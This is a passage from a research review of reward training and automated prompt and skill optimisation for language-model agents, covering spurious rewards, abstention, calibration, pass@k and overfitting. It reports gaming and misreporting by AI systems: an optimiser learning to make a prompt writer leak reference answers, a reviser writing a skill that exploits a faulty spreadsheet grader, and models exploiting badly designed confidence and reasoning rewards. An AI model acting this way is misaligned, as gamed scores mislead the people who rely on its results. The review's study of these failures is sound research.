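| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. Good reasoning would therefore have helped on these puzzles, but the model didn't learn it from answer rewards alone. This fits the earlier point that GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs sometimes.

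Adding CIR or SR to the reward also worked, and it required no worked examples. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could game the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the results with a stricter version of SR that deletes restatements of the question. SR still improved under that version. The added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks that the model almost never got right.

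### When answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, on average, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. This condition holds for the earlier agent whose sound method was right 90% of the time and whose unsound method was right 20% of the time.

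Wen and colleagues then repeated the training that produced DAPO-Qwen-32B from Qwen2.5-32B, which used 17,000 mathematics problems and a variant of GRPO. They used another language model to check the reasoning behind each right answer, and the share with correct reasoning rose during training. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question only about 70% of the right answers had correct reasoning. Once every attempt in a group reaches the right answer, GRPO has no signal left, so more training on the same questions can't fix the remaining faulty reasoning.

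Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may merely have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors. In a test that doesn't depend on the judge in the same way, they trained fresh copies of the original model on reasoning collected at different stages of training. Copies trained on reasoning from later stages performed better, even when the judge had found errors in that reasoning.

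The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because the tasks differed. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the ReasoningGym tasks, too, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR fell on 63% of tasks. Model size may also matter, since SR generally rose when Yu and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

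The measures also differ, as an example from Yu and colleagues' MATH run shows. The problem asks for the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with the wrong corners, gives it a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and also gets 4.5. This reasoning could do well on both CIR and SR, because the answer depends on it and a reader could follow it to 4.5, but a judge of correctness should reject it. It is the same kind of false pass as the invoice script with two cancelling bugs.

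Answers that are hard to reach by accident reduce this problem. For multiple-choice questions, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) proposes designing the wrong options so that a model with faulty reasoning picks one of them rather than the right option by chance.

### Rewarding proof steps as well as answers

Another remedy is to check the reasoning. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for logic problems in which the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or undecidable given some facts. The model writes a separate argument for each possibility. For "true" and "false" it also writes a formal proof, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects.

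Ordinary GRPO gives the whole response one reward, based on the final answer and the format. The step-reward version also rewards each argument separately, based on whether it reaches the right verdict, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether it agrees with the final answer. This extra reward affects only the text of that argument.

Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 90.00% before training, 92.70% after ordinary GRPO training with the answer reward, and 93.67% with step rewards added. The step rewards therefore added 0.97 points, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test problems. The full system reached 96.53%, but it also lets the model use Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs at test time, so most of its lead over ordinary GRPO doesn't come from the training reward.

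Accuracy depended on applying each reward to the right text. When Chen and colleagues applied each step reward to the entire response, accuracy fell to 90.76%, lower than with no step rewards. Swapping the rewards between the "true" and "false" arguments lowered it to 72.75%.

This is a weak test of step rewards, because a model that starts at 90% has little room to improve. The theory predicted that step rewards would help most on long tasks that the model almost never completes. The step rewards also used both the known verdict and the proof checks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of checking proofs.

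### Random and wrong rewards that raise scores

Chen and colleagues also ran a control in which each response received a random reward between 0 and 1, regardless of its answer. Accuracy still rose from 90.00% to 91.94%, about 70% of the gain from the answer reward.

Shao, Li and colleagues had already reported a more dramatic case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

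| What earned reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards helped other models much less. With random or wrong rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo models usually stayed about the same or fell. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed the score on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

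Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers included code 65% of the time before training and about 90% or more afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. But more frequent use of code can account for only part of the improvement. If both kinds of answer kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points, and using code every time would add less than 12.

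In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to *clipping* as the reason random rewards can favour some habits. Clipping is the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, GRPO stops raising a token with a probability of 0.02 once it reaches 0.024. A token at 0.9 would have to reach an impossible 1.08, so its increases are never clipped. Random increases and decreases then don't quite cancel, and common habits become more common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect and that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong attempts for a random reward to reinforce.

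In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

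The prompt format also mattered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back up to its score without the template. They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

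The matter isn't settled, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards did work on new problems. The paper compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, when the training data had become more curated and task-focused. Both versions trained on the same saved attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the earlier version, the later version improved by 4.5 points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. When the attempts came from the later version, the later version improved by 13.7 points and the earlier one by 2.9.

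Some of these averages depend on a few lucky runs. The 4.5-point gain is an average over 16 runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run alone contributes about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. Identifying it requires a test with known answers, so random rewards don't remove the need for them.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The training prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so training must have brought out a way of responding that the model already had.

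*Exploration vs Exploitation*, Wu and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues may all be partly right, since they studied different models and problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the question as open. Even so, a higher score after training is good evidence that a reward taught the model something only if it clearly exceeds the score from training the same starting model with random rewards, preferably on problems newer than the model.

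### Guessing and abstaining

Right-or-wrong rewards favour a guess over an honest "I don't know", and models trained with them tend to guess. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

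The usual remedy for guessing gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, the model trained with this reward still abstained at a meaningful rate. But in *KARL* (2026), the same reward made abstention rise rapidly while accuracy declined.

*KARL* traces the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always scores better, especially when only one attempt abstains. If the model then starts abstaining on questions it could have answered, all eight attempts may abstain and earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no signal to bring the answers back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and notes that several earlier projects ran into an "abstention trap" in practice.

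*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question, for agents that search for information. Before training, the method estimates the probability p that the model will answer a question correctly, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. The average reward for answering is p, so abstaining is the better choice only when p is below 0.5. The method also adjusts the abstention reward during training to guard against collapse.

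*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a surprisingly generous reward, with 1 point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. An agent that cared only about this reward would never risk an answer. What prevents this is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. After training, the results were:

| Benchmark | Questions the model declined | Accuracy when answering, before | Accuracy when answering, after |
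|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 55.2% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 27.5% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

On PopQA, this works out to about 18% of all questions answered correctly, 27% wrongly and 55% declined. The share answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms. That seems a good trade if a wrong answer does real harm, but a poor one if the user can easily check the answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* similarly found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

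### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, the model can always answer and state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces a method called RLCR, in which an answer with stated confidence q earns

v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This equals 2qv − q², the reward from the theory section that is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right.

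In the paper's experiments, RLCR brought stated confidence much closer to actual accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong training moved the two further apart. Accuracy stayed high on questions like those used in training and on other kinds.

But if the confidence penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose the penalty is doubled, making the reward v − 2(q − v)². A model that has a 30% chance of being right and honestly reports 0.3 would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. With the single penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.3² = 0.09 on average, which is better than 0.

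Models learn to exploit badly designed confidence rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 models with several such rewards. Where the reward allowed it, the models collected points for low confidence by giving wrong answers. Most of these were abstentions, which the experiment counted as wrong. Two of the rewards could be exploited this way, and accuracy fell in three of the four model-reward combinations that used them.

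Most of these methods ask the model to write its confidence as a number, and it tends to use only a handful of values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to two special tokens. In the paper's experiments on mathematics and code, this method had the best accuracy and calibration. The code results suggest that confidence training can also help under execution feedback, since a patch that is unlikely to pass is also a guess.

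### Variety and the pass@k test

A model that is rewarded for passing gets no extra reward for knowing several ways to pass, and training tends to make it rely more on the ways it already uses. Researchers measure this loss of variety by comparing pass@k before and after training, for small and large k.

Suppose a developer tests an agent on ten tasks before and after training. The original agent solves each task 20% of the time. The trained agent solves six of the tasks every time and the other four never. With one attempt per task, the original agent solves 20% of the tasks on average and the trained agent solves 60%. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the original agent's average rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while the trained agent stays at 60%. With 16 attempts, the original agent averages 97% and the trained agent still solves 60%.

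In practice, researchers make n attempts at each task, count the m that pass, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of eight attempts pass, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to several model families and training algorithms on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models (the versions before reward training) did better when k was large. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that reward training mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, in which a model copies a stronger model's reasoning, could add new reasoning patterns.

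Wen and colleagues object that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct.

The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with the trained model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, which the earlier paper would predict. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another older competition set, where the base model could find sound solutions given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

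This answers the objection for hard mathematics questions with short answers, but it depends on a judge that can recognise correct reasoning. The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues needs no such judge, because its answers are long decimals such as 6490.42220471333, which are almost impossible to guess. Training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past what they regarded as the base model's ceiling. On MATH-500, they had used the base model's success rate over 16 attempts as that ceiling. Reward training can therefore do more than make existing successes more frequent, at least on problems that combine many simple steps.

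How much a model improves seems to depend on the starting model. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo versions that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. With the same correct-answer reward, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. The order of the training tasks may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, usually ordered from easier to harder tasks, can take a model beyond its base version.

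### Whether execution rewards narrow behaviour too

The mathematics of narrowing is the same whether a pass comes from matching a known answer or from running tests, so training on test results should narrow an agent in the same way. Consistent with this, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that base models overtook trained ones on programming tasks at large k.

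This doesn't always happen, though. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled DeepSeek model it was trained from. The trained model had higher pass@k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, at up to 1,024 attempts. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1, also outperformed its starting model on the latest version, although at large k the two differed only on medium and hard problems, because both eventually solve the easy ones.

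Lucky guesses are a smaller concern here, since a program has to produce the right output on every test. Incomplete tests could still inflate the results, because a wrong program is more likely to pass in 1,024 attempts than in one. That would probably help the weaker starting model more, so it is unlikely to explain the trained model's lead.

These comparisons don't show that execution rewards preserve variety better than answer rewards. AceReason's training included mathematics as well as code, and its starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, while DAPO-Qwen-32B started from a plain base model. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one with each signal, on tasks of similar difficulty and compare their pass@k.

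### What training makes models forget

Training on one kind of task can damage abilities the model already had. There is a mathematical reason to expect less damage from rewards than from copying examples. The earlier agent chose solution A 60% of the time, solution B 1% of the time, and failing solutions 39% of the time. The smallest change that makes it pass every time, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps A and B in the same proportion, at about 98.4% and 1.6%. The divergence of the changed agent from the original is −ln 0.61, or about 0.49.

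If the agent copies an expert who always uses B, the divergence is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, more than nine times as large. If the expert always uses A, it is only 0.51. Copying should therefore cause more forgetting when the examples differ greatly from what the model would have written, and not much more when they are similar.

SWE-RL, which rewarded patches for resembling the correct one, allows a rough comparison between training on rewards and imitating worked examples. After training, the copy of the model that imitated worked examples scored lower on mathematics and the reward-trained copy did not, but the drop came mainly from badly formatted answers.

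Wen and colleagues found that imitating suitable examples can work nearly as well as reward training. They trained the original Qwen2.5-32B to imitate reasoning from the reward-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B, and it almost matched that model on AIME, both with one attempt per problem and with many. They didn't compare what the two models had forgotten outside mathematics.

Reward training can also make models lose any behaviour that the reward ignores. Right-or-wrong rewards nearly eliminated abstention in *TruthRL*, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments some models stopped writing reasoning that a reader could follow. Training on examples of such behaviour can help preserve it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, training on examples of abstaining before the reward training could make models better at recognising questions they should decline,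 although it had to be done carefully.

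## Experiments on rewriting an agent's instructions: overfitting and leaked answers

A reviser edits an agent's instructions after seeing a handful of failures, but the agent reads those instructions on every later task. A fix for one task can therefore become a rule for all of them, which is called *skill overfitting*. Suppose the invoice agent miscounts because one supplier puts the day first in its dates, and the agent reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The reviser adds the rule "always read the day first". The agent now gets this folder right, but next month it will misread dates from American suppliers.

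The other risk is answer leakage. The reviser can give the answer away without writing the number 17, for example by adding an instruction such as "invoices 12 and 31 are overdue too." Both problems raise practice scores more than scores on new tasks, so experiments need to include test tasks that the reviser has never seen.

### How much of the gain reaches new tasks

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared six ways of writing skills. Five rewrite a skill after each round of practice, for up to 20 rounds, and the sixth writes a skill only once. All six used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), the same agent and the same division of tasks, and the test tasks were not used until each method's final skill had been selected. The six benchmarks covered spreadsheets, software bugs, two kinds of biomedical programming, scientific visualisation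 and health questions.

The test tasks were often harder than the training tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent solved 42.5% of the training tasks and only 27.5% of the test tasks without any skill. Piao and colleagues therefore measured each skill's gain over the same agent without a skill, and defined

retention = gain on test tasks − gain on training tasks.

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Five of these kept their whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. The published scores give these averages for the 21 skills:

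| Benchmark | Skills that improved in training | Average training gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 13.8 points | 4.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| The other three | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| All | 21 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

A little more than half of the improvement carried over, though small changes in the results could alter the split into five, 13 and three. Of the five skills that kept their whole gain, one did so because the agent solved one more of 17 test tasks, and the other four did so by margins of 0.4 points or less. Choosing skills because they did well in training also selects some that were lucky, and their gains would shrink on new tasks even if every rule in them were sound.

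Repeated rewriting can't be the only cause of the loss either, because the skill that was never rewritten also gained less on the test tasks than on the training tasks. Its gain fell from 10 points to 5 on SpreadsheetBench and from 7.5 to 2.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

The text of the skills is more direct evidence of overfitting. In one run on the biomedical programming tasks, a skill included a rule to create summary files when a task required them. In round nine, the optimiser SkillOpt changed the rule to create a summary file for every task. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5, a difference of two tasks in each case. Other skills that transferred badly hard-coded the column names or output file of a training task as if every task shared them.

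General rules can also help. In round two of the same run, SkillOpt had added checks that all required files existed and that tables had the right numbers of rows and columns. Those edits raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. But with the run's final skill, the agent solved only 15% of the training tasks, compared with 42.5% without a skill.

### Whether a judge can spot overfitting

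Detecting overfitting by reading a skill would take much less compute than running the skill on new tasks. Piao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to score each finished skill without showing it any results. The most heavily weighted criterion was whether the skill described a reusable procedure or hard-coded the details of particular tasks.

They then compared every pair of skills on the same benchmark. In 108 of 126 pairs, or 86%, the skill with the higher judge score also had the higher test score. Their own method, GSO, won on every benchmark and appears in 36 of the pairs, which may have made those pairs easier to judge. Without them, the agreement is still at least 80%. Agreement was weakest on SpreadsheetBench, at 13 of 21 pairs, or 62%, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

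The judge was much worse at predicting the effect of single edits. For each of 45 edits, it estimated the chance that the edit would fix a task and the chance that it would break one. The correlation between its estimates and the actual change in test score was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on the biomedical tasks. It expected both of the SkillOpt edits above to do harm, and was right about one. A finished skill full of narrow rules is probably easy to recognise, but the effect of one rule depends on which tasks come up. Developers could use a judge to rank finished skills, but they still need to test each edit by running the agent with it.

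### When further rounds do harm

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVOREG*, followed one SkillOpt run on SpreadsheetBench through eight epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch, they tested the skill on two sets of new tasks: one that resembled the training tasks, and one that involved the same kinds of work on workbooks with more varied structures.

| Test set | After 4 epochs | After 8 epochs |
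|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | 54.2% | 61.7% |
| More varied structure | 46.7% | 37.5% |

A developer who tested only on familiar workbooks would have kept rewriting the skill, although it was getting worse on unfamiliar ones. By the end, the skill was 23.6 times its original length. This was a single run, but He and colleagues saw a sharper fall when they removed their optimiser's memory of past edits.

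Nie and colleagues adapted three techniques that limit overfitting in neural networks:

- *Skill dropout* hides some of the existing instructions while the agent practises and the reviser writes an edit, then restores them. The edit is then less likely to depend on the exact wording of the other instructions.
- *Complexity control* reacts when an edit adds a lot of structure. An editing model can keep, merge, rewrite or delete instructions, but only the new ones and a few related old ones.
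- *Counterexample validation* starts from a training task that the agent solves with both the old and the new skill. It alters the task to challenge an assumption behind the edit, and runs both versions again. If only the new one fails, the system gets one chance to repair it.

A folder of American invoices would be a good counterexample to the rule about reading the day first, because the agent would handle it correctly with the old instructions but not with the new ones.

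Across three systems for evolving skills, these techniques consistently limited how much the skills grew. Performance stayed competitive, and there were several improvements in transfer and in later stages of learning. The effect on length is clearer than the effect on performance, and a shorter skill isn't necessarily more general, since even a rule as short as "Always read the day first" may not apply to other tasks.

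### Tracing leaked answers

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage at each stage of a method that optimises the prompts of a team of agents. When the team fails a training task, the method looks for the agent whose prompt needs changing. It gives a hint to one agent at a time, starting with the last in the chain. The hint is based on the correct answer or the output requirements. If the team then succeeds, a model compares that agent's original and corrected outputs and writes feedback on its prompt. Another model groups similar feedback and turns each group into one general piece of advice.

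The answer could pass through all these stages into the final prompt. Chu and colleagues used a language model to look for it on five benchmarks:

| Stage | Outputs with answer content |
|---|---|
| Corrected outputs | 218 of 973 (22.4%) |
| Feedback on single tasks | 112 of 973 (11.5%) |
| Generalised feedback | 0 of 312 |

Some of the content in the first row is unavoidable, because the corrected output of the last agent in the chain may be the right answer itself. Generalising the feedback seems to remove the rest, but even with a perfect detector, the true rate could be as high as about 1% when no cases are found in 312.

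The model that rewrites the prompts also sees a few sample tasks, and details from particular tasks ended up in 3 of the 48 final prompts. One published prompt, for answering questions from several documents, uses the politician Dan Boren's date of birth and the population of Madeira in 2011 as examples. It leaves the date and the number blank, so it doesn't reveal the answers, but these details don't help with other questions.

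The prompts also helped on other benchmarks, so leaked answers can't explain most of the improvement. Prompts optimised on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, raised success on a similar benchmark from 24.3% to 51.2%.

Generalising the feedback affected performance less than it affected leakage. Generalising the pieces of feedback in each group, instead of joining them end to end, raised the score from 72.7% to 73.9% on HotpotQA and from 92.4% to 95.2% on PUPA, a test of protecting private information. Only the gain on PUPA is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

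Batching similar feedback together, instead of mixing it at random, also helped, adding 2.3 points on HotpotQA but only 0.3 on PUPA. Even with both steps, many edits were too narrow. About 72% improved results on the failures they came from, but only 27% of those also improved results on the validation set.

### An optimiser that learns to pass on the answer

A reviser may leak answers, even if its instructions forbid it, because leaking raises the score. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) encountered this in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* while producing guidelines for people on what to include in a request to a language model.

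One model, the prompt writer, simulated a user. It received a vague request together with the reference answer and followed the current guideline to write a fuller request. A second model, the solver, saw only the fuller request and attempted the task. An optimiser then revised the guideline to raise the solver's score.

The optimiser found guidelines that made the prompt writer reveal the answer, despite its instructions not to. On a set of Python problems, one guideline required the writer to specify the loop bounds, comparison operators and starting index values of the reference code, which left the solver mostly copying out a known program.

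Richter and colleagues added a filter that measures how much of the answer a prompt copies. It takes every sequence of six characters that appears in the answer but not in the original request, and computes

λ = the share of these sequences that also appear in the new prompt.

They set a limit between 0.25 and 0.45 for each benchmark, so that almost all properly written requests would pass. The writer gets up to eight tries, and if every prompt exceeds the limit, the solver receives the original vague request. A second check rejects phrases such as "The answer is".

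With the filter, the prompts copied less directly from the reference answer, and another model had more difficulty reconstructing the answer from them. But the filter can miss paraphrases. A guideline published for the Python problems, produced with the filter in place, still tells the writer to "Describe the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer". The filter also has trouble with short answers. The invoice count, 17, is too short to contain a six-character sequence, and the phrase check would catch "The answer is 17" but not "the count is three less than 20".

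The headline results are hard to interpret because the prompt writer had the reference answers to the test problems. GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.6% of the Python problems with prompts written under the optimised guideline, and 77.0% with the benchmark's own full descriptions. Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in those descriptions. They are at least partly right, since one hidden test requires the value None for an empty string, which nobody could guess from the task. But the prompt writer may have passed on the method from the reference answers as well as the missing requirements.

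### Gates that reject bad edits

HarnessEvolve, the Huawei method that turns known answers into reference paths, checks each edit before testing it. A language model scores each changed file from 0 to 1 by how much it embeds failed training questions and their answers, and the method rejects any file that scores above 0.8. It also rejects files with more than five newly added worked examples. The optimising agent receives the reason for a rejection and can revise the edit.

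When Jiang and colleagues removed this gate in an ablation on the cloud network questions, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, to 80.1%. They removed both checks together, so the effect of the leakage check alone is unknown.

The accuracy was measured on separate test questions, so leaked training answers could not have raised it directly. They can still harm the optimisation, because an edit that contains the answers to the current batch will improve the score on that batch, and the method may accept it instead of an edit that would have helped with new questions.

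When scores are noisy, a rule that keeps only edits with a higher test score can discard many good ones. Suppose an edit raises an agent's true success rate from 40% to 45%, and a developer runs the old and new versions once each on 20 tasks. If the results vary independently, the better version scores strictly higher only a little over half the time.

*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from HarnessEvolve for this reason. Its method accepts the new skills after every epoch and reduces the noise by running each training task three times. A harmful edit therefore stays in place until the reviser detects the failures it causes. In some runs, training scores rose far more than validation scores.

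### Showing the reviser more of the answer

In EvoSkill v2, one agent, the reviser, writes skills for another, the solver. The reviser can read the answers to training tasks, but the solver sees only the skills. The reviser never receives answers, attempts or scores from the validation and test tasks. A training answer could still end up in a skill, but it wouldn't help with the test tasks, because Huang and colleagues put related tasks in the same set.

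They also varied how much information the reviser received, which is close to the comparison missing from the Alibaba experiments. In one condition the reviser received only the pass or fail result of each training attempt, while in the other it received detailed information about the correct answers. The solver, tasks and scoring stayed the same. The test was three attempts at each of 104 difficult spreadsheet tasks, and the agent passed 81 of the 312 attempts when given no skill.

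| Optimiser | Passes with pass-or-fail feedback | Passes with detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 85 | 101 |
| SkillOpt | 107 | 102 |
| EvoSkill v2 | 105 | 126 |

Detailed answers helped EvoSkill v2 and SkillBoost, while SkillOpt did slightly worse with them. SkillOpt's loss could easily be due to chance. Repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result, so 312 attempts provide less evidence than 312 independent ones would. The optimisers also received different amounts of detail. EvoSkill v2 could open the whole expected workbook, SkillOpt received every wrong cell with its correct value, and SkillBoost received only the first wrong cell. EvoSkill v2's reviser is also an agent that can run commands, which may help it use a full workbook.

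A known answer therefore seems to give a reviser useful information beyond the pass-or-fail score, provided the test tasks are kept separate. This fits the HarnessEvolve result, in which answers helped most when used to locate a mistake.

Separating the tasks doesn't protect against a faulty grader. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found that the grader compared the values stored beside spreadsheet formulas without recalculating them. The reviser then wrote a skill that told the solver to repair a formula's text and never recalculate it. This is reward hacking through written instructions, and a faulty grader would reward it on new tasks too, so a held-out test wouldn't expose it. Huang and colleagues now recalculate every formula before grading.

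### Writing a new skill for each task

GSO, the method that Piao and colleagues propose, keeps only a general guide to writing skills, with six parts on matters such as reading the task, choosing tools and checking the result. For each task, a model uses the guide to write a new skill, which the system discards afterwards. For the invoice folder, the guide might include an instruction to find out how dates are written before reading any. The model would then write the rule "these dates put the day first" into the temporary skill, and the system would discard it before the American invoices arrived.

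Training changes only the guide. After a failure, a model decides which of the guide's six parts should have prevented it and rewrites that part. The system keeps the change only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks.

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks. Its lead over the best other method ranged from 4.3 points on HealthBench to 22.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 47.5% of the tasks. But GSO also makes an extra model call to write each skill, checks its own output and can retry once if it finds a problem. The other methods couldn't retry, and Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of GSO produced the gain.

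Less overfitting does not seem to fully explain GSO's scores. On SpreadsheetBench, GSO scored 12.5 points higher than using no skill on the training tasks and 32.5 points higher on the test tasks. Avoiding overfitting would make the two gains similar, but the test gain was more than twice the training gain. Running the original, untrained guide with the same extra attempt would show how much the training contributed.

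### When the agent writes its own tests

If the agent isn't given a known answer, that answer can't leak into its skill, but the agent needs another way to tell whether the skill works. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents write their own tests. The agent starts with only a task description and its working environment, and searches the web for documentation, code and facts that it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It excludes the benchmark's name from its searches to avoid finding the answers. It then writes skills for the task, while a separate model session turns the checkable facts into tests. If the tests fail, the agent revises the skills, up to three times by default.

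On SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical tasks in 11 fields, this raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5% to 43.6%. The best competing automated method reached 34.7%, and skills written by people reached 44.5%. The results for GPT-5.2 were similar.

The self-made tests were weak checkers, however. Yan and colleagues compared them with the real tests in 84 cases, 49% of which earned some reward from the real tests. Among cases that passed the self-made tests, the figure was only 57%, so 43% of the passes were false. Among those that failed, it was still 31%. In a sample of 15 tasks, the self-made tests addressed 89% of the purposes of the real ones, as rated by another model, so a test suite can cover the right subjects and still miss many errors.

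An agent that keeps revising its skill against such tests can overfit them, just as it can overfit known answers. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% without a skill. With a skill it had written, it scored 82.7% with a limit of three rounds of revision, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten.

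## Audits of test suites and answer keys

An audit is a search for errors in the tests and answer keys developers already use. To find a false pass, an auditor runs a passing patch and the gold patch on the same new inputs and compares the results. For the invoice task, the colleague's script could stand in for the gold patch. If it counts 9 overdue invoices in a new folder and the agent's script counts 12, the agent's script needs a closer look.

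The agent may be right even when the two scripts give different results, since the task description might not specify, for example, whether an invoice due today is overdue. Matching results are also inconclusive, because the auditor can try only a limited number of folders.

### Early program repair

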